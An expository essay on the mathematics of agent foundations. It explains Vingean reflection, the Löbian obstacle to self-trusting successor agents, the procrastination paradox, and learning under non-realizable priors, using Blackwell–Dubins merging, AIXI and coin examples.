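# Non-realizability as the learning-theoretic successor to Vingean reflection

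## Agents, priors and the two problems as first posed

Vingean reflection and non-realizability are two problems in the mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Vingean reflection is the problem of reasoning about an agent more intelligent than oneself, such as a successor one is about to build, without being able to predict exactly what it will do. The name comes from the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict the behavior of agents smarter than they are. Non-realizability is a term from learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what an algorithm can learn from data and how fast. A learning problem is non-realizable when the process that produces the data is not among the possibilities the learner started with.

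In both cases an agent has to deal with something it cannot model exactly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, studied the successor problem first, mostly with formal logic. Vanessa Kosoy and others later described it as a case of non-realizability and developed new mathematics for learning under that condition. Whether both lines of work address the same difficulty is disputable and depends on how some terms are defined.

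### Environments, hypotheses and regret

In learning theory, an agent and an environment take turns. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and usually a reward, a number whose total the agent tries to make large. Formally, the environment is a function that takes the history so far and the latest action and gives a probability for each possible next observation. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action for every history. For example, suppose an agent guesses heads or tails before each toss of a coin and earns one point for a right guess. The coin and the scoring make up the environment. One policy is to guess the face that has come up more often so far, and heads when they are tied.

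The agent does not know the coin's bias. A hypothesis is a possible description of the environment, such as a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 on every toss, independent of earlier tosses. The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses to which the agent gives any weight, and the prior is the distribution of those weights before the first toss. Suppose the class contains only two hypotheses, a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads and a coin with a 0.3 chance, and the agent gives each a weight of one half. After each toss, the agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed outcome under that hypothesis, then rescaling the weights so that they sum to one. Each head multiplies the odds on the 0.7 coin by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3, so after *h* heads and *t* tails the odds are (7/3)^(*h*−*t*). If the coin really is the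 0.7 one, *h* − *t* grows by 0.4 per toss on average, and the agent soon becomes nearly certain of the coin's bias.

That learning problem is realizable, meaning that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. Game theorists say that the prior in such a problem has a "grain of truth". The true environment's prior weight matters little as long as it is above zero. Had the agent started with a weight of one in a thousand on the 0.7 coin, nine more heads than tails would have made that coin the most probable. A weight of zero would have stayed at zero, because updating only multiplies it.

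If the coin is instead fair, neither hypothesis is true, so the problem is non-realizable and the prior is misspecified. The lead of heads over tails is then a random walk without drift, which goes arbitrarily far in both directions and always returns to zero. The agent will at some point be 99.9 percent sure of the 0.7 coin, later just as sure of the 0.3 coin, and will keep alternating between the two forever. *Embedded Agency*, by the MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant (2019), lists this kind of endless oscillation first among the things that can go wrong without realizability.

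Regret measures what ignorance costs. It is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the hypothesis that is true. For a policy π in an environment μ over *n* steps,

$$\mathrm{Regret}_n(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi'}[r_1+\dots+r_n]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[r_1+\dots+r_n].$$

With the 0.7 coin, the best policy is to guess heads every time, which earns 0.7 points a round. An agent that guesses at random earns 0.5, so its regret after 100 rounds is 20 points. The Bayesian agent follows the majority policy given above and soon stops guessing tails, so its regret levels off. Learning theorists usually require regret per step to shrink to zero whichever member of the class is true.

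The Bayesian agent's bad beliefs about the fair coin do not reduce its reward, because no guess is better than any other. But suppose the coin instead alternates, starting with tails. When the count is level, the agent guesses heads and the coin falls tails. Tails are then ahead, so the agent guesses tails and the coin falls heads. The agent is wrong in every round, while a policy that followed the pattern would always be right, so the agent's regret after *n* rounds is *n*. More data does not help, because no hypothesis in the class describes the pattern.

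### AIXI

An obvious remedy is a larger hypothesis class, and AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, has about the largest one that anyone has worked with: all computable environments. Its rule for choosing the action at step *k*, with planning up to step *m*, is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

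The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal computer and *q* is a program for it. The last sum runs over every program that, given the agent's actions, would output exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r*, and it gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length ℓ(*q*). This is the Solomonoff prior, a formal version of Occam's razor in which a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. The bracket is the total future reward. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the agent may observe and pick the best action at each later step. AIXI is an ordinary Bayesian planner with a prior over an enormous class of environments. Every environment in that class is computable but AIXI is not, so none of its hypotheses describes AIXI itself. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore non-realizable for the first.

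### How MIRI divided the subject

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) list four topics that bear on whether an agent reasons reliably: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. They do not list non-realizability by name, but they come closest to it under realistic world-models. They observe that Solomonoff's theory treats the learner and the world as separate except for a channel of observations, whereas a real agent is a process inside the world it studies. They ask which environments contain a given agent, and what a simplicity prior over those environments would look like. They call this problem naturalized induction.

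Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. One example is a box with one input chute and two output chutes, connected by a Rube Goldberg machine that sends a ball to one exit or the other. Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about which machine is in the box. It cannot represent a reasoner who knows exactly which machine it is but cannot work out where the ball will emerge, because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner knows every consequence of what they know without any computation.

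The problem of Vingean reflection arises from self-improvement. People may build a moderately capable system that then builds, or turns itself into, a much more capable one, and the outcome depends on how well the first system reasons about the second. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the first system must judge its successor's design more abstractly than the textbook method does, which is to compute what the successor would do in each situation. If the first system could do that, it would already know the successor's actions, and the successor would be no smarter. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone, whose obedience to rules of engagement engineers could verify with existing methods, with an artificial general that has to run a whole war and invent strategies no one foresaw.

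A reference page titled *Vingean reflection* gives a milder example. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue switched it on against Garry Kasparov without knowing what moves it would make. They knew how it searched, which gave them good grounds to believe it was trying to win. The page also extends the problem to cases where the "successor" is just the same agent a minute later. A chess player who decides to think for another minute is relying on thoughts it cannot yet predict.

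Fallenstein and Soares wrote a MIRI technical report on Vingean reflection, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced that January as a study of reliable reasoning by self-improving agents. That work relied on formal proof, and Gödel's theorems caused problems for it early on.

The four topics overlapped from the start. In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein say that an agent's reasoning about a world that contains it is inherently a matter of logical uncertainty, and they concede in a footnote that an agent that handled logical uncertainty perfectly would also reason well about building successors. They single out Vingean reflection because mistakes there would do so much damage, and because they expect it to show what sort of logical uncertainty a theory has to handle. If the two problems had a common root in MIRI's early program, it was the lack of a theory of logical uncertainty,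 not a prior that leaves out the truth.

### The same division, five years later

Demski and Garrabrant reorganized the problems around a contrast between two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence, is smaller than it, and is made of the same stuff. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, but nobody has a comparable theory of Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant sort what is missing under four headings: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

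Demski and Garrabrant now give non-realizability its own name and place it under world-models. Emmy cannot store even one fully accurate hypothesis about a world that includes her, so the truth is outside her prior and the usual theorems about Bayesian learning lose an assumption they depend on. Vingean reflection comes under delegation, as the requirement that an agent be able to trust its future self to pursue its goals without predicting precisely what that self will do. For example, someone driving to an unfamiliar city plans the route but leaves the individual turns of the wheel for later. The obstacle is again logical omniscience, because a Bayesian that knows its future actions will be rational therefore knows which actions they will be and has nothing left to take on trust.

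They warn against reading the headings as a strict division, and two of their remarks bear on whether the problems are one. The first is that, to an agent inside the world, its future self "is just another part of the environment". On that view, a successor is one more thing to learn about, and a failure to model it is a failure to model the environment. The second remark suggests that the problems are distinct. An agent much smaller than the world might still have the right hypothesis about it, in the sense of knowing the true physics and the initial conditions, but be able to derive only a rough idea of what follows. Such an agent has its grain of truth but lacks the computing power to use it.

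### Kosoy's starting point

Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which updates a program Kosoy first described in 2018, begins with the problems with AIXI and groups them under five headings: limits on computing power, guarantees for particular environments, goals that concern things the agent never observes, the privileged place AIXI gives to its own point of view, and the description of real agents that fall short of the ideal. Non-realizability belongs to the second.

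AIXI does best on average over its prior, by construction. But an agent lives in only one world, and Kosoy wants guarantees that hold for each environment individually, typically bounds on regret. Three problems make such guarantees hard to get. The first is traps, which are irreversible steps after which no later learning can recover the loss. If action A leads to permanent misery and B to permanent bliss in one environment, and the reverse holds in another, no agent can have low regret in both. The second is passwords. An environment that gives reward only after the right string of *n* binary digits is short to describe but takes on the order of 2^*n* attempts to learn. Kosoy attributes both problems to how theorists define guarantees. The third, non-realizability, is more serious because the fault may lie in the definition of the agent. A learner with limited computing power needs hypotheses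 for which it can find good policies with a reasonable amount of computation. These are usually hypotheses that are easy to simulate, and theorists can't assume that the real environment is among them. They understand non-realizable learning well for tasks such as classification and prediction, but much less well for agents whose actions change what happens next.

None of the five headings is about successors. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* discusses self-improvement later, among the research directions, in a model of an agent that can run programs and learn about computations from their outputs. Kosoy relates this model to MIRI's work on logical uncertainty and notes that, if the world is computable, such an agent can describe it exactly, "modulo uncertainty about computations". This is close to Demski and Garrabrant's second remark, though Kosoy reaches it from the opposite starting point.

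### Three claims about succession

Someone who calls non-realizability the successor to Vingean reflection may mean any of three things.

The 2014 and 2023 agendas are weak evidence that researchers moved their attention from Vingean reflection to non-realizability, because different people wrote them nine years apart. They fit that historical claim loosely, since the 2014 agenda treats Vingean reflection as a main topic and the 2023 agenda lists non-realizability as a defect.

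The inclusion claim is that reasoning about a successor is a special case of non-realizability. The argument is that the successor is part of the environment and the predecessor cannot hold an exact hypothesis about anything that complex, so the true environment is outside the predecessor's hypothesis class. The step about exact hypotheses is the most open to doubt, because a predecessor that wrote its successor's source code has an exact description of it, much as the reasoner with the Rube Goldberg box knows the machine. Whether that description counts as a hypothesis depends on whether a hypothesis has to come with its predictions already worked out.

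The strongest claim is that solving non-realizability would be sufficient to solve Vingean reflection. This does not follow as easily as it seems to from Vingean reflection being a case of non-realizability, because solutions in learning theory are guarantees that hold only under certain conditions. Regret bounds commonly assume that there are no traps, and handing control to a bad successor may well be a trap.

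A commenter on the forum post *World-models containing self-models* explicitly tries to join the problems. Suppose an agent considers every hypothesis of up to *l* bits that runs for at most *t* steps. There are about 2^*l* of them, so the agent needs about 2^*l* · *t* steps. A hypothesis that describes the agent must therefore use at most *t* steps to model a computation about 2^*l* times as long. For *l* = 30 the factor is about a billion. The commenter suggests that a theory of how this could work would solve a large part of logical uncertainty, naturalized induction and Vingean reflection together. This is close to the sufficiency claim, except that the gap in the calculation is in computing time. A hypothesis with *t* steps might still describe the agent usefully, if there were an account of what it means to reason well about a computation too long to run.

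## Vingean reflection: approving a successor whose moves cannot be predicted

The chess computer Deep Blue ran computations too long for a person to carry out. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia to which the MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed heavily, uses it to explain the idea behind Vingean reflection. The principle is that, where perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. If someone could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, they could play those moves themselves against any opponent. They would then play at least as well as Deep Blue, so Deep Blue would not be the better player. Programmers who want a program that beats them at chess therefore have to give up predicting its moves.

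Vinge met the same limit as a writer. He wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and when he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

The argument rules out predicting every move, but a beginner can still often see that a grandmaster will recapture a piece. The argument fails in games simple enough to solve. Anyone who has mastered tic-tac-toe already knows the best reply to every move, and a more intelligent opponent can only choose among equally good moves.

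A reader's comment on the Arbital entry objects that Deep Blue follows a finite list of instructions, so a person with enough paper could carry them out by hand and predict every move exactly. The reader correctly concludes that the principle holds only under time limits. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second, so a person who managed one a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. But the argument still holds, because someone who worked out Deep Blue's moves on paper would also be playing as well as Deep Blue, just extremely slowly. Predicting and playing take the same computation, so the principle compares agents that have a given amount of time and equipment. Arbital allows for this with the qualification that the programmers cannot predict the moves "without machine aid".

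### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

As a chess program improves, its opponents become less sure of its next move and more sure of the result. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, and Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains it with a thought experiment.

Before each of Deep Blue's turns, a human opponent writes down a probability for every legal move. These forecasts can be well calibrated even if the player knows very little. If there are 20 legal moves, giving each 5 percent is enough. Now replace Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a program that picks each move at random using the probabilities the player would give Deep Blue's moves in that position. On any given turn, the player assigns the same probabilities to both programs' moves, but still expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

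The difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue is clearest after a surprise. Suppose the program gives up its queen, a move to which the player had assigned a probability of 1 percent. If the program is Deep Blue, it rated the sacrifice above every alternative, including the move the player thought best. The sacrifice is probably stronger than the player realized, and the obvious move was probably weaker than it looked, so the player should expect to do worse than before. If the program is RandomBlue, it selected the sacrifice at random. The player had good reason to think the move bad and should now expect to win sooner.

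These expectations are sensible, but they break the rules of probability. Write *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on for the moves of a game, counting both sides. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it:

$$P(m_1,\dots,m_n)=P(m_1)\,P(m_2\mid m_1)\cdots P(m_n\mid m_1,\dots,m_{n-1}).$$

RandomBlue's moves have the same probabilities as the player's forecasts for Deep Blue, and the player responds to a given position in the same way against either program. Every possible game therefore has the same probability against both. The total probability that the program wins is also the same, so a perfectly consistent player could not expect to lose to one and beat the other.

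A logically omniscient player would be consistent in this way. Given Deep Blue's code, the player would know each move for certain, so RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue. A real player cannot multiply out move forecasts over every possible game, and instead believes Deep Blue will win because of what they know about how the program searches and what it searches for. As Arbital puts it, the player's beliefs about the consequences of the moves are not contained in their beliefs about the moves.

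An agent deciding whether to build a successor needs more than a list of the successor's probable actions in each situation. Such a list would describe something like RandomBlue and omit the information that makes the successor worth building.

An observer can sometimes recognize intelligence without knowing its goal. Arbital's example is a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. Human engineers could see that the cables carried electricity efficiently, and infer that capable designers had built the machine, without knowing what the electricity was for. To approve a successor, the predecessor also has to know that the successor's goals are acceptable.

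### Proving things about actions nobody has listed

MIRI's researchers wanted a formal model of an agent that approves a successor on such abstract grounds. The textbook method of computing the successor's actions could not provide one, so they turned to agents that use formal proofs. MIRI conceded in its summary of the 2015 technical report on Vingean reflection that real agents were unlikely to act entirely on proofs, but called proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time. Soares and Fallenstein add the practical reason that engineers already use formal logic where they want very high reliability, as in autopilot software.

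A proof can cover cases that nobody has listed, as when a mathematician proves that the square of every odd number is odd without checking each one. The theory of tiling agents, which studies agents that approve successors similar to themselves, turns this into a rule. The successor's observations, internal states and actions may appear only inside quantifiers, the logical phrases "for every" and "there exists". A predecessor that followed the rule would prove that, for every observation, whatever the successor does in response is safe, rather than proving that it brakes at a red light and drives on at a green one.

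Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a simple agent of this kind. The agent makes one observation *o* and takes one action *a*. A function EU(*o*, *a*) gives the expected utility of the action, and the agent has a definition of this function in the language of set theory. It also has a fallback policy *f*, which could be as modest as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component, the suggester, may propose a different action, but only together with a proof that

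$$\mathrm{EU}(o,a)\ \ge\ \mathrm{EU}(o,f(o)).$$

The proof has to be in some fixed formal theory *T*, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the fallback action otherwise. Anyone who believes that *T* proves only true statements can conclude that the agent will never do worse in expected utility than its fallback. That conclusion does not depend on knowing what the suggester will propose, so it complies with the quantifier rule.

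### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the suggested action is to replace the agent with a successor of the same design, which has its own theory *T*′, fallback policy *f*′ and utility function EU′. The successor's policy π′ gives an action for each observation *o*′. Fallenstein and Soares assume that *T* proves two facts about the world: that the action really does install the successor, and that the successor would do at least as well as the predecessor's fallback even if it only ever used its own fallback. The predecessor then needs one more theorem, that the successor always does at least as well as its own fallback. Write φ(*o*′, *a*′) for the statement EU′(*o*′, *a*′) ≥ EU′(*o*′, *f*′(*o*′)). The predecessor can try to reuse the argument that justified its own design:

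1. The successor's source code shows that, for every observation *o*′, it either takes the fallback action or takes an action *a*′ for which it has a proof of φ(*o*′, *a*′) in *T*′.
2. If it takes the fallback action, φ is true because the two sides of the inequality are equal.
3. If it has a proof of φ, then φ is true.
4. So φ is true of whatever the successor does.

*T* can establish the first two steps. The third infers that a statement is true from the fact that *T*′ proves it. For *T* to take that step, it has to contain the assumption that *T*′ is sound, meaning that *T*′ proves only true statements. With □ for "there is a proof in *T*′ that", the assumption is

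$$T\vdash\ \forall n:\ \Box_{T'}\,\varphi(n)\rightarrow\varphi(n).$$

If an agent keeps its way of reasoning when it rewrites itself, its successor's theory *T*′ is the same as its own theory *T*, so Löb's theorem applies. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a theory *T* containing basic arithmetic can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ" only if *T* also proves φ.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ". Add the negation of φ to *T* as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that φ is false, and therefore that *T* does not prove φ. This is equivalent to the enlarged theory being consistent, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, which means that *T* proves φ.

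If *T* contains the assumption that its own proofs of φ are reliable, it proves φ(*o*′, *a*′) for every observation and every action. Every action is then provably at least as good as the fallback, so the suggester can justify anything. Limiting the assumption to statements about safety does not help, because *T* would then prove all such statements, whether or not they are true. If the assumption covers all statements, it covers "0 = 1", so *T* proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

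Without the assumption, the agent cannot take the third step. An agent that uses ZFC cannot justify a successor that also uses ZFC, even an exact copy of itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes this problem, known as the Löbian obstacle. The proof fails even when everything *T* assumes about the environment is true.

Given a valid proof of φ in *T*, the agent can check it and accept φ. But the predecessor can't know which proofs its successor will find, so it needs a general statement about proofs that nobody has found yet, and *T* does not provide one. In a March 2015 announcement from MIRI, Patrick LaVictoire gives a similar reason for the institute's interest in Löb's theorem, saying that it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

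The forum post *escaping the loebian obstacle* argues that the problem is illusory because any agent that acts on its proofs must already believe that its logic is sound, even though it cannot prove this within the logic. The agent will therefore expect the conclusion of any valid proof it meets to be true, even if another agent wrote the proof. This works for proofs that the agent has met. But the predecessor has to decide whether to approve its successor before the successor has produced any proofs, so it would have to use its belief in soundness as a premise. If the premise belongs to *T*, Löb's theorem applies. If it belongs to a stronger theory, the predecessor is reasoning in that theory and its successor is left with a weaker one.

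The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a machine cannot verify a new version that uses the same theory. It also cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than remaining a Gödel machine, because it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a machine using one might accept any policy, including, by luck, the best one.

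### Trust that runs out

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, and let each *T*ₙ₊₁ be *T*ₙ with the added assumption that *T*ₙ is sound. An agent that starts with *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, because *T*₇ includes the assumption that *T*₆ is sound. That successor can approve one that uses *T*₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses *T*₀ and cannot approve another by the same argument. Mathematicians have good reason to think that all these theories are consistent, because the proof needs only an assumption about large infinite sets that they commonly use to show that ZFC is consistent.

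Each generation can prove less than its predecessor, which is odd for agents that are supposed to be getting smarter. For example, *T*₇ proves that *T*₆ is consistent, which *T*₆ itself cannot prove. A higher starting number delays the end, but perhaps not by much. If an agent has to approve its future self before each further minute of thought, a million levels will last less than two years.

### The procrastination paradox

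Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others tried to avoid the obstacle by replacing proofs with probabilities. Their system had a different problem, the procrastination paradox, which arises when an agent trusts its successors too much.

An agent wants a button to be pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in the same situation at the next step with the same source code. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. At the next step nothing has changed, so it reasons the same way and waits again, and the button is never pressed.

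In the suggester model, pressing has utility 1 and is the fallback action, while waiting has the utility that the same agent obtains at the next step. If *T* contains the assumption that its own proofs are reliable, the agent can prove that its next self will do at least as well as the fallback. The agent therefore has a valid proof that waiting has utility at least 1 and is as good as pressing.

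At each step, the reasoning defers the button press to the next step, but it never shows that the deferral ends. If there is a last step at which the agent can act, it has to press the button by then, and its earlier selves are right to rely on that. The paradox also disappears if pressing later is worse than pressing now, because waiting is then no longer as good as pressing. I doubt the paradox can be ignored as a quirk of infinite futures, because a method of reasoning that proves a falsehood about an infinite future is unsound. Here the falsehood is that the button will be pressed, since an agent that always waits obviously never presses it.

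An agent that uses plain ZFC does press the button. It cannot prove that its next self will do well, so it takes the fallback action of pressing it. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

### Trusting successors about some things only

One approach is to trust a successor's proofs only when they concern certain kinds of statement. Fallenstein showed in 2013 that there is an infinite sequence of sound theories, *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, and so on, in which each theory proves that the next is reliable about statements of the form "for every time *t*, *P*(*t*) is true", where a computer could check *P*(*t*) separately for each *t*. For example, *P*(*t*) could be "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world". An agent that uses *T*₁ can approve a successor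 that uses *T*₂, which can approve one that uses *T*₃, and so on.

If a statement of this form is false, it fails at some definite time. But no finite wait can show that "someone will eventually press the button" is false, so the restricted trust does not cover it. Every theory in the sequence proves only true statements, so no agent in the line can prove that the button will be pressed when it won't be.

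The restriction is less severe than it looks, because it still allows claims that compare plans. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent whose utility is a sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted so that the total stays finite. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every pair of cutoff times, the first plan's rewards up to its cutoff plus the most it could still earn afterwards are at least the second plan's rewards up to its own cutoff. If the rewards and discounts are computable fractions with a computable total, a computer can check each of these comparisons, so the whole claim has the required form.

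A toy model in the forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* shows how much the exact wording of the rule for approving successors matters. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. X can check instantly whether Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of the whole numbers, proves a given statement.

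If X accepts only exact copies of itself, it is a winner but cannot accept an improved successor. Accepting Y when PA proves that Y is a winner is more flexible, but X then rejects itself because of Gödel's theorem. A natural repair is to accept Y when PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". Under this rule, X accepts every program, including ones that refuse chocolate. PA can prove from the definition of a winner that if X accepts Y, then X is a winner only if Y is one. So if PA proves that X accepts Y, it also proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", which is the condition for X to accept Y. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that X accepts Y, then X accepts Y". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that X accepts Y.

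A rule that counts steps does work. A program loses in one step if it says no to chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that says no, and so on. X accepts Y when PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X says yes to chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step. If PA is sound, no successor it accepts can lose in one step either, so X cannot lose in two. The same argument rules out every larger number of steps. Unlike the reasoning about the button, this argument has a definite starting point. Under this rule, X accepts itself and every program that PA proves to be a winner. But the model gives X unlimited access to what PA can prove, which removes the limit on computing power that Vinge's principle depends on.

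Researchers are still looking for ways around the Löbian obstacle. *Working through a small tiling result*, a forum post from May 2025, obtains a basic form of tiling by having a program prove that safety proofs will exist in the future instead of proving safety directly. This avoids the step from "provable" to "true", though the post describes the method as likely to be brittle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) turn to agents that reason with probabilities, to which the obstacle does not apply.

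### What a solution had to deliver

These failures show what a theory of Vingean reflection had to provide. The predecessor must be able to approve a successor without predicting its actions, or the successor can't be smarter. Approval must not weaken the agents' reasoning with each generation, as it does in the sequence from *T*₇ to *T*₀, because self-improvement has no natural last generation. The successors must also keep the original goals, a requirement that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff included in their definition of tiling.

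Preserving an agent's goals requires more than copying them into its successor. In the procrastination paradox, the agent passes on its goal exactly, because its source code never changes, but it never presses the button.

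## Non-realizability: learning when the truth is outside the prior

The tiling results concern what an agent can prove about a successor before seeing it act. Learning theory is about how good an agent's beliefs become as data comes in. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a strong result about this for priors that have a grain of truth.

Take first an agent that only watches. Let μ be the true probability distribution over infinite sequences of observations. Let ξ be the agent's belief, which is the average of its hypotheses weighted by the prior. The theorem assumes that μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, meaning that every event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under μ. It concludes that, with μ-probability one,

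$$\sup_A\,\bigl|\,\xi(A\mid x_1\dots x_t)-\mu(A\mid x_1\dots x_t)\,\bigr|\;\to\;0.$$

The supremum covers every event *A*, including events about the whole infinite future. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) applies this to the puzzle of how anyone can learn that all ravens are black from seeing finitely many. If all ravens are black and the prior has a grain of truth, the agent's probability for "all ravens are black" tends to one.

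A grain of truth is enough to satisfy the assumption. If the prior gives μ a positive weight *w*, then ξ(*x*) ≥ *w*μ(*x*) for every finite sequence *x*, so any event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ξ. The assumption is slightly weaker, though. Suppose a coin has a 2/3 chance of heads until its first tail and is fair from then on. Someone certain that the coin is always fair gives the true description no weight, but their forecasts are exactly right after the first tail. The assumption can't be weakened much further, because *Merging and testing opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that if an agent gives every finite history positive probability, its forecasts can merge with the truth only if absolute continuity holds.

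For an agent that acts, the theorem applies to the histories that its own policy produces. Leike derives that the reward the agent expects from its policy converges to the reward the policy earns. This result covers only the policy the agent uses. Suppose an agent earns half a point a round in a room with a closed door. It assigns probability 0.1 to the hypothesis that the next room gives one point a round forever, and 0.9 to the hypothesis that the next room gives nothing and has no way back. Going through the door has an expected reward of 0.1 points a round, so the agent stays. If the first hypothesis is true, the agent never finds out, and it earns half a point less each round than it could, even though its predictions about its own room are all correct.

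A predecessor that has never handed over control is in a similar position. Even if its prior contains a grain of truth, merging does not guarantee that it will correctly predict what would happen if it handed over control. Extra exploration helps in some environments. Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis from the posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Leike shows that its regret per step shrinks to zero if the environment has no traps, but the door in the example may be a trap.

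### Where the proof needs the grain of truth

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, gives a proof based on the likelihood ratio

$$Z_t=\frac{\mu(x_1\dots x_t)}{\xi(x_1\dots x_t)},$$

which measures how much better the truth has predicted the data so far than the agent has.

1. Absolute continuity guarantees a density *Z*, the likelihood ratio for a whole infinite sequence. *Z*ₜ is then the agent's expectation of *Z* after *t* observations.
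2. Expectations of a fixed quantity settle down as information accumulates, so *Z*ₜ converges to *Z*. With μ-probability one, the limit is finite and greater than zero.
3. The largest disagreement between the two forecasts, over all events, equals the agent's expectation of |*Z* − *Z*ₜ| divided by 2*Z*ₜ. The numerator goes to zero and the denominator does not, so the disagreement vanishes.

If the forecasts still differed on any event, the ratio could move again, but by then it has almost stopped moving.

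Without absolute continuity, the first step fails because there is no such density. One example is the fair coin from the opening section, watched by an agent that believes the chance of heads is either 0.7 or 0.3. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the ratio of the data's true probability to its probability under the agent's belief is (0.25/0.21)^50, or about 6,100, and it keeps growing by roughly 9 percent a toss. If the agent had given the fair coin a prior weight of one in a thousand, the ratio could never have passed 1,000. The event "half of all tosses will land heads in the long run" has probability one under the truth and zero under the agent's belief. No finite amount of data changes either probability, so the largest disagreement stays at its maximum of one.

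### Laplace's rule on two patterned coins

Forecasts can still be useful when they fail this test. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, illustrates the range of outcomes with an agent that believes a coin has some fixed bias, with all biases equally likely and the tosses independent. Bayes' rule then gives Laplace's rule of succession. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

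$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

If the coin has a fixed bias, the forecast converges to it by the law of large numbers. Gelb reasonably counts this as a case where the prior is not misspecified, but the prior spreads its weight over a continuum and gives each single bias a probability of zero. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem therefore does not apply, as QuantEcon points out for a coin with a bias of 0.65. The agent's forecasts become accurate for the next toss, or the next hundred, but never for events such as "the long-run frequency is exactly 0.65".

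If the coin instead alternates, with tails on odd tosses and heads on even ones, the forecasts of heads after one to six tosses are 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and 1/2. They converge to 1/2, which is the best forecast any fixed bias can give. It gives a useful estimate of the number of heads in the next thousand tosses, but it misses a pattern that would make every toss predictable.

In Gelb's other example, the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on. The forecast at the end of each run is as follows.

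| Run just ended | Tosses so far | Heads so far | Forecast of heads | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 3 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.400 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 6/9 ≈ 0.667 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 6/17 ≈ 0.353 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 22/33 ≈ 0.667 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 63 | 21 | 22/65 ≈ 0.338 | 64 heads |

Each run is longer than all the earlier runs combined, so it always moves the forecast back across 1/2. The forecast swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and at the end of each run the forecast favors the face that is about to stop coming up.

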